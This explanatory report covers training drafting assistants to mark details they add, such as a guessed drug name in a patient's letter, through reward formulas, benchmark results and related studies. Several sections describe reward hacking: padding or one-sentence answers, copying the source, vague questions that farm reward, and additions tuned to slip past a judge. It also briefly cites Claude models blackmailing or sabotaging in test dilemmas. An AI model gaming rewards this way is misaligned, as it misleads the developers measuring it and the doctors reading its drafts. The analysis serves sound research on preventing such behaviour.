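In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. GenProve uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The reward is

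R = αS + βP

Here S measures how closely the text resembles the reference answer, P measures whether the links are right, and α and β are weights. The two parts are

S = (1/n) Σⱼ 1(cⱼ ≥ 0.45) × ROUGE-L(tⱼ, rⱼ)

P = (1/M) Σₖ 1(dₖ ≥ 0.50) × F1ₖ

The model's answer has n sentences and the reference has M. For each sentence tⱼ in the model's answer, rⱼ is the closest reference sentence, and cⱼ is the similarity between their embeddings. ROUGE-L measures how many words two sentences share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. P instead starts with each reference sentence k, finds the closest sentence in the model's answer, with similarity dₖ, and compares their links. F1ₖ is the F1 score for the model's links, treating the reference's links as the correct answers. The 1(…) terms make badly matched pairs score zero.

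To see what this would reward in a drafting assistant, treat the chest-pain account as the document. Suppose the reference sentence is "I stopped the water tablets because they made me dizzy", with one link to the account's last sentence, labelled quotation. The model writes "I stopped furosemide because it made me dizzy" and gives the same link and label. Six words match in order, out of eight in the model's sentence and ten in the reference, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 6 / (8 + 10) ≈ 0.67. The link matches exactly, so F1 is 1. If both weights are 1 and the sentences are similar enough to count, the reward is 1.67 out of 2:

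| What the model writes | Label | S | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I stopped the water tablets because they made me dizzy" | Quotation | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| "I stopped furosemide because it made me dizzy" | Quotation | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| "I stopped furosemide because it made me dizzy" | Inference | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The model loses a third of a point for the guess. It loses another full point if it labels the guess honestly, because the link must match the reference in every part, including the relation.

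### GenProve's results

Wei and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared the trained version with 14 models that had only received instructions. The table shows five of the 15, with F1 for the links as a percentage and a judge model's scores for each relation out of 5:

| Model | Link F1 | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
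| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 32.5 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

GenProve came first overall, and three human raters agreed with that ranking on a sample of 200 questions. However, it had an advantage because it was trained on data in the same format as the test, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones it beat. Inference was the weakest of the three relations for all five of these models and most of the others. A model scored 0 if it never used a relation that the reference answer called for, so some of the low scores probably reflect models that rarely labelled anything as an inference.

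Wei and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time. METEOR, in the last column, is another measure of similarity to the reference, and falls sharply when content is missing:

| Training | Link F1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 51.2 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then similarity reward only | 24.7 | 36.9 | 25.1 |
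| Fine-tuning, then link reward only | 60.3 | 38.7 | 55.0 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all the gain in link accuracy, although reinforcement learning did raise the judge's overall score from 2.62 to 3.14.

The last two rows look like reward hacking. S averages over the sentences the model writes, so a model can score well by writing only one safe sentence, which would explain the collapse in METEOR. P averages over the reference sentences, so it doesn't penalize extra sentences. A model trained on P alone could pad its answers, which would lower ROUGE-L while leaving METEOR fairly high. In a message to a doctor, the similarity reward alone could encourage omissions, and the link reward alone could let an added claim such as "the pain spreads to my left arm" go unpenalized.

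### A label for what the model added

GenProve's labels come from *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a dataset in which people traced sentences in finished texts back to their sources. *TROVE* also had a fourth label, "others", which Wei and colleagues dropped because it was rare and too vague to train on. Their experts also removed or corrected examples with unsupported claims, so the training data contained no additions labelled as such. This is sensible for a system that should stick to its documents, but a drafting assistant most needs a label for what it added itself.

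Restoring the "others" category wouldn't help, because TROVE used it for cases such as contradiction and negation. TROVE's texts also contained no hallucinations, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

A version for drafting would need to label single claims instead of whole sentences. It would also need a fourth label, "added by the model", with a link to whatever prompted the addition, such as "the water tablets". Finally, it would need to check the labels against both the account and the model's draft. In the furosemide example, "added by the model" would then get full marks and "quotation" would get zero.

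The training examples could take fairly little work to make. A developer could take matched accounts like those for testing, one with "my furosemide" and the other with "the water tablets", and pair both with the draft "I discontinued furosemide". The drug name comes from the user in the first pair and from the model in the second, so nobody has to judge its source. A model that ignored the account and labelled every drug name the same way would get half of these pairs wrong.

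The difference may still be hard to learn. GPT-4o mistook 311 of TROVE's 672 inferences for compression, even when a search program had found the likely source sentences. The same mistake in a draft would treat an inferred "furosemide" as a rewording of something the user said. People didn't agree especially well on the relations either, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

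Some evidence suggests that models have information they could use for such a label. The word "furosemide" looks the same in a draft whether the user or the model supplied it, but the model's internal state may differ. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four open models simple questions, such as the capital of France, with or without a document that gave the answer. The researchers then asked each model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. But when the researchers copied in the stored internal state from another run with the same question and answer, the report always matched the run the state came from.

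So the models relied on a trace left while they were answering, rather than just rereading the document. Training might teach an assistant to use a similar trace when it labels its own additions. However, the researchers kept only runs in which the original report was as expected, so they did not establish how accurate such reports are in general. A drug guessed from "the water tablets" is also a harder case, because it comes from both the account and the model's knowledge.

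### Training on altered accounts

Another approach is to change the source text so that it contradicts what the model knows, and reward the model for following the text. An early example, *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022), replaced "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in a passage about a country that borders Belarus and Romania, and trained a model to give two answers, Brazil from the passage and Ukraine from its own knowledge. In other training examples, the passage was empty or irrelevant, and the correct answer from the passage was "unanswerable".

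A model trained only on ordinary passages correctly answered 66.8% of questions about altered passages. The two-answer model, trained with both kinds of extra example, correctly answered 84.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary passages fell by about one percentage point. It needed both kinds to keep its two answers apart. When the passage contradicted its knowledge, it gave the same answer twice in 18% of cases, compared with 92% when it was trained without the unanswerable examples.

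The two-answer format suits drafting. Before writing a letter, an assistant could record "water tablets" as what the user said and "furosemide" as its own guess, then use only the user's version in the letter. The unanswerable examples matter more here than the altered ones, because "furosemide" fills a gap in the user's account rather than contradicting it. Training therefore needs accounts with missing facts, paired with drafts that leave those facts out.

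In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on 10,000 made-up questions, some about altered passages. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 11 tasks rose from 47.7 to 70.3. Replacing the altered passages with ordinary ones made the gains smaller.

Their first attempt shows how a model can game this kind of training. When only short answers earned a reward, the model learned to copy pieces of the passage even when asked for full sentences. Its writing-quality score dropped to 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the final version, and the faithfulness measure became meaningless because copied text is always faithful. A drafting assistant trained this way could copy the user's account instead of writing the document.

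Si and colleagues fixed this by also rewarding a longer answer if the model could work out the correct short answer from it alone. That reward checks that the longer answer contains the right fact, but not whether it adds anything else. If the question was why the user stopped, "I stopped my water tablets (furosemide) because they made me dizzy" would pass even if the model had guessed the drug's name.

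### Rewards for asking questions

Developers can reward an assistant for asking about a missing fact, such as the name of the drug, so that it doesn't have to guess. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used professional writing tasks, such as lesson plans, and hid the recommended procedure and the required format from the model. The model could ask a simulated user up to five questions. The simulated user was another language model that could see the hidden text. A question earned 1 point if the answer drew on any hidden sentence and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document.

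When a small Qwen model asked the questions, the documents met 50% of the requirements before training and 65% after. Fine-tuning on example conversations lowered the figure to 46%, so imitation alone did not teach the model what to ask.

The reward is easy to game, because "Tell me more" can get as much reward as a precise question. *InfoPO* (2026) calls this problem "open-question reward hacking". Some of the trained model's questions also look odd. One begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which a teacher would expect the assistant to work out. The simulated user could see the answer, so asking it to do the work increased the reward. The hidden information was also about how to write the document, whereas a drafting assistant needs facts from the user's life.

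Later rewards are more selective. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores a question by how much the reply helps a separate, unchanging copy of a model reach the correct result y:

gain = log P(y | conversation, reply) − log P(y | conversation)

If the reply "it says indapamide on the box" raises the probability of the right drug from 0.05 to 0.95, the gain is log 19, or about 2.9. A reply that adds nothing has a gain of 0. The reward in *Asking What Matters* (2026), designed for software tasks, gives equal weight to whether a question is new, specific, answerable and relevant. Answerability would matter if the user had thrown the box away and couldn't check the drug's name. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) partly rewards questions for containing keywords linked to the missing information, so a model could earn points by listing keywords.

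None of these rewards clearly discourages leading questions. A simulated user who knows the drug was indapamide will answer "Was it furosemide?" with a correction, and the model gets credit for the information, but a real patient may just say yes. Developers could make some simulated users agree with wrong suggestions and penalise the model whenever a false detail gets into the draft that way.

### Penalties for unmarked additions

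The most direct reward would subtract points for each addition the draft doesn't mark. There seem to be no published results for this in drafts of users' own statements, but some of the problems are easy to predict. A penalty alone favours a draft that says almost nothing, so the reward also has to count the user's facts:

R = F/6 − 0.2 × U

F is the number of facts from the chest-pain account that the draft includes and credits to the user. The six facts are the tight feeling, its uncertain start, the stairs, the father's heart, the stopped tablets and the dizziness. U is the number of unmarked additions, and 0.2 is an arbitrary weight.

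| Draft | F | U | Penalty alone | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original draft | 2 | 5 | −1.0 | −0.67 |
| "I would like to talk about my health" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A draft that credits every claim to the assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A word-for-word copy of the account | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A tidy draft in the user's words | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty alone can't distinguish between the last four drafts. The full reward ranks the copy and the tidy draft above the two useless drafts. To distinguish the copy from the tidy draft, training needs a readability score and long, disordered accounts, which testing also needs.

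The assistant could also exploit whatever counts the additions. Suppose a judge model catches an unmarked addition with probability q, the penalty is w, and sounding more professional earns g from the rest of the training. Adding the claim pays whenever

g > q × w

With w = 0.2 and a judge that catches three in ten plausible guesses, the expected penalty for such a guess is 0.06. A larger penalty would help, but it would also punish honest rewording more heavily whenever the judge wrongly flagged it. Training would shift the assistant's additions towards the kinds the judge misses, so the measured rate of additions would fall faster than the true rate. The developer can partly check for this by removing a known fact from some accounts and searching the drafts for it, for example for the word "furosemide", since the search doesn't depend on the judge.

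A penalty for additions also encourages leading questions. If the user says yes to "Was it furosemide?", the drug name becomes a user-supplied fact and the assistant avoids the penalty. Anyone who trains an assistant with this penalty should therefore train it to ask neutral questions at the same time.

### Whether the habit would carry over

An assistant trained to mark its guesses in letters to doctors might still invent details, such as the weather, in a police statement. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar failure to generalize when they tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits, while a much smaller set of conversations in which the model gave users reasoned ethical advice improved both. Their work concerned blackmail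 and sabotage, so it only suggests that a drafting assistant should be trained on many kinds of document and taught why a reader, such as a doctor, needs to know who supplied a fact.

Research on faithfulness to a source gives mixed evidence on whether training on one task helps with others. Si and colleagues trained a Llama model on questions about passages, and it also became more faithful when summarising news and simplifying text, by 10 and 7 percentage points respectively. When they trained a Qwen model with an older method that uses only news summaries, its summaries became more faithful, but its accuracy on questions about altered passages fell from 61.0% to 47.9%.

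A developer can test whether the assistant also marks its additions in kinds of documents it wasn't trained on by leaving one kind, such as insurance claims, out of the training and using it only for the test. The assistant could also learn to mark additions where users don't want them marked, as in a short story, where the user wants it to make things up. The training therefore needs some tasks in which unmarked additions are welcome, so that the assistant learns to mark them only when a reader will take the text as someone's account of what happened.
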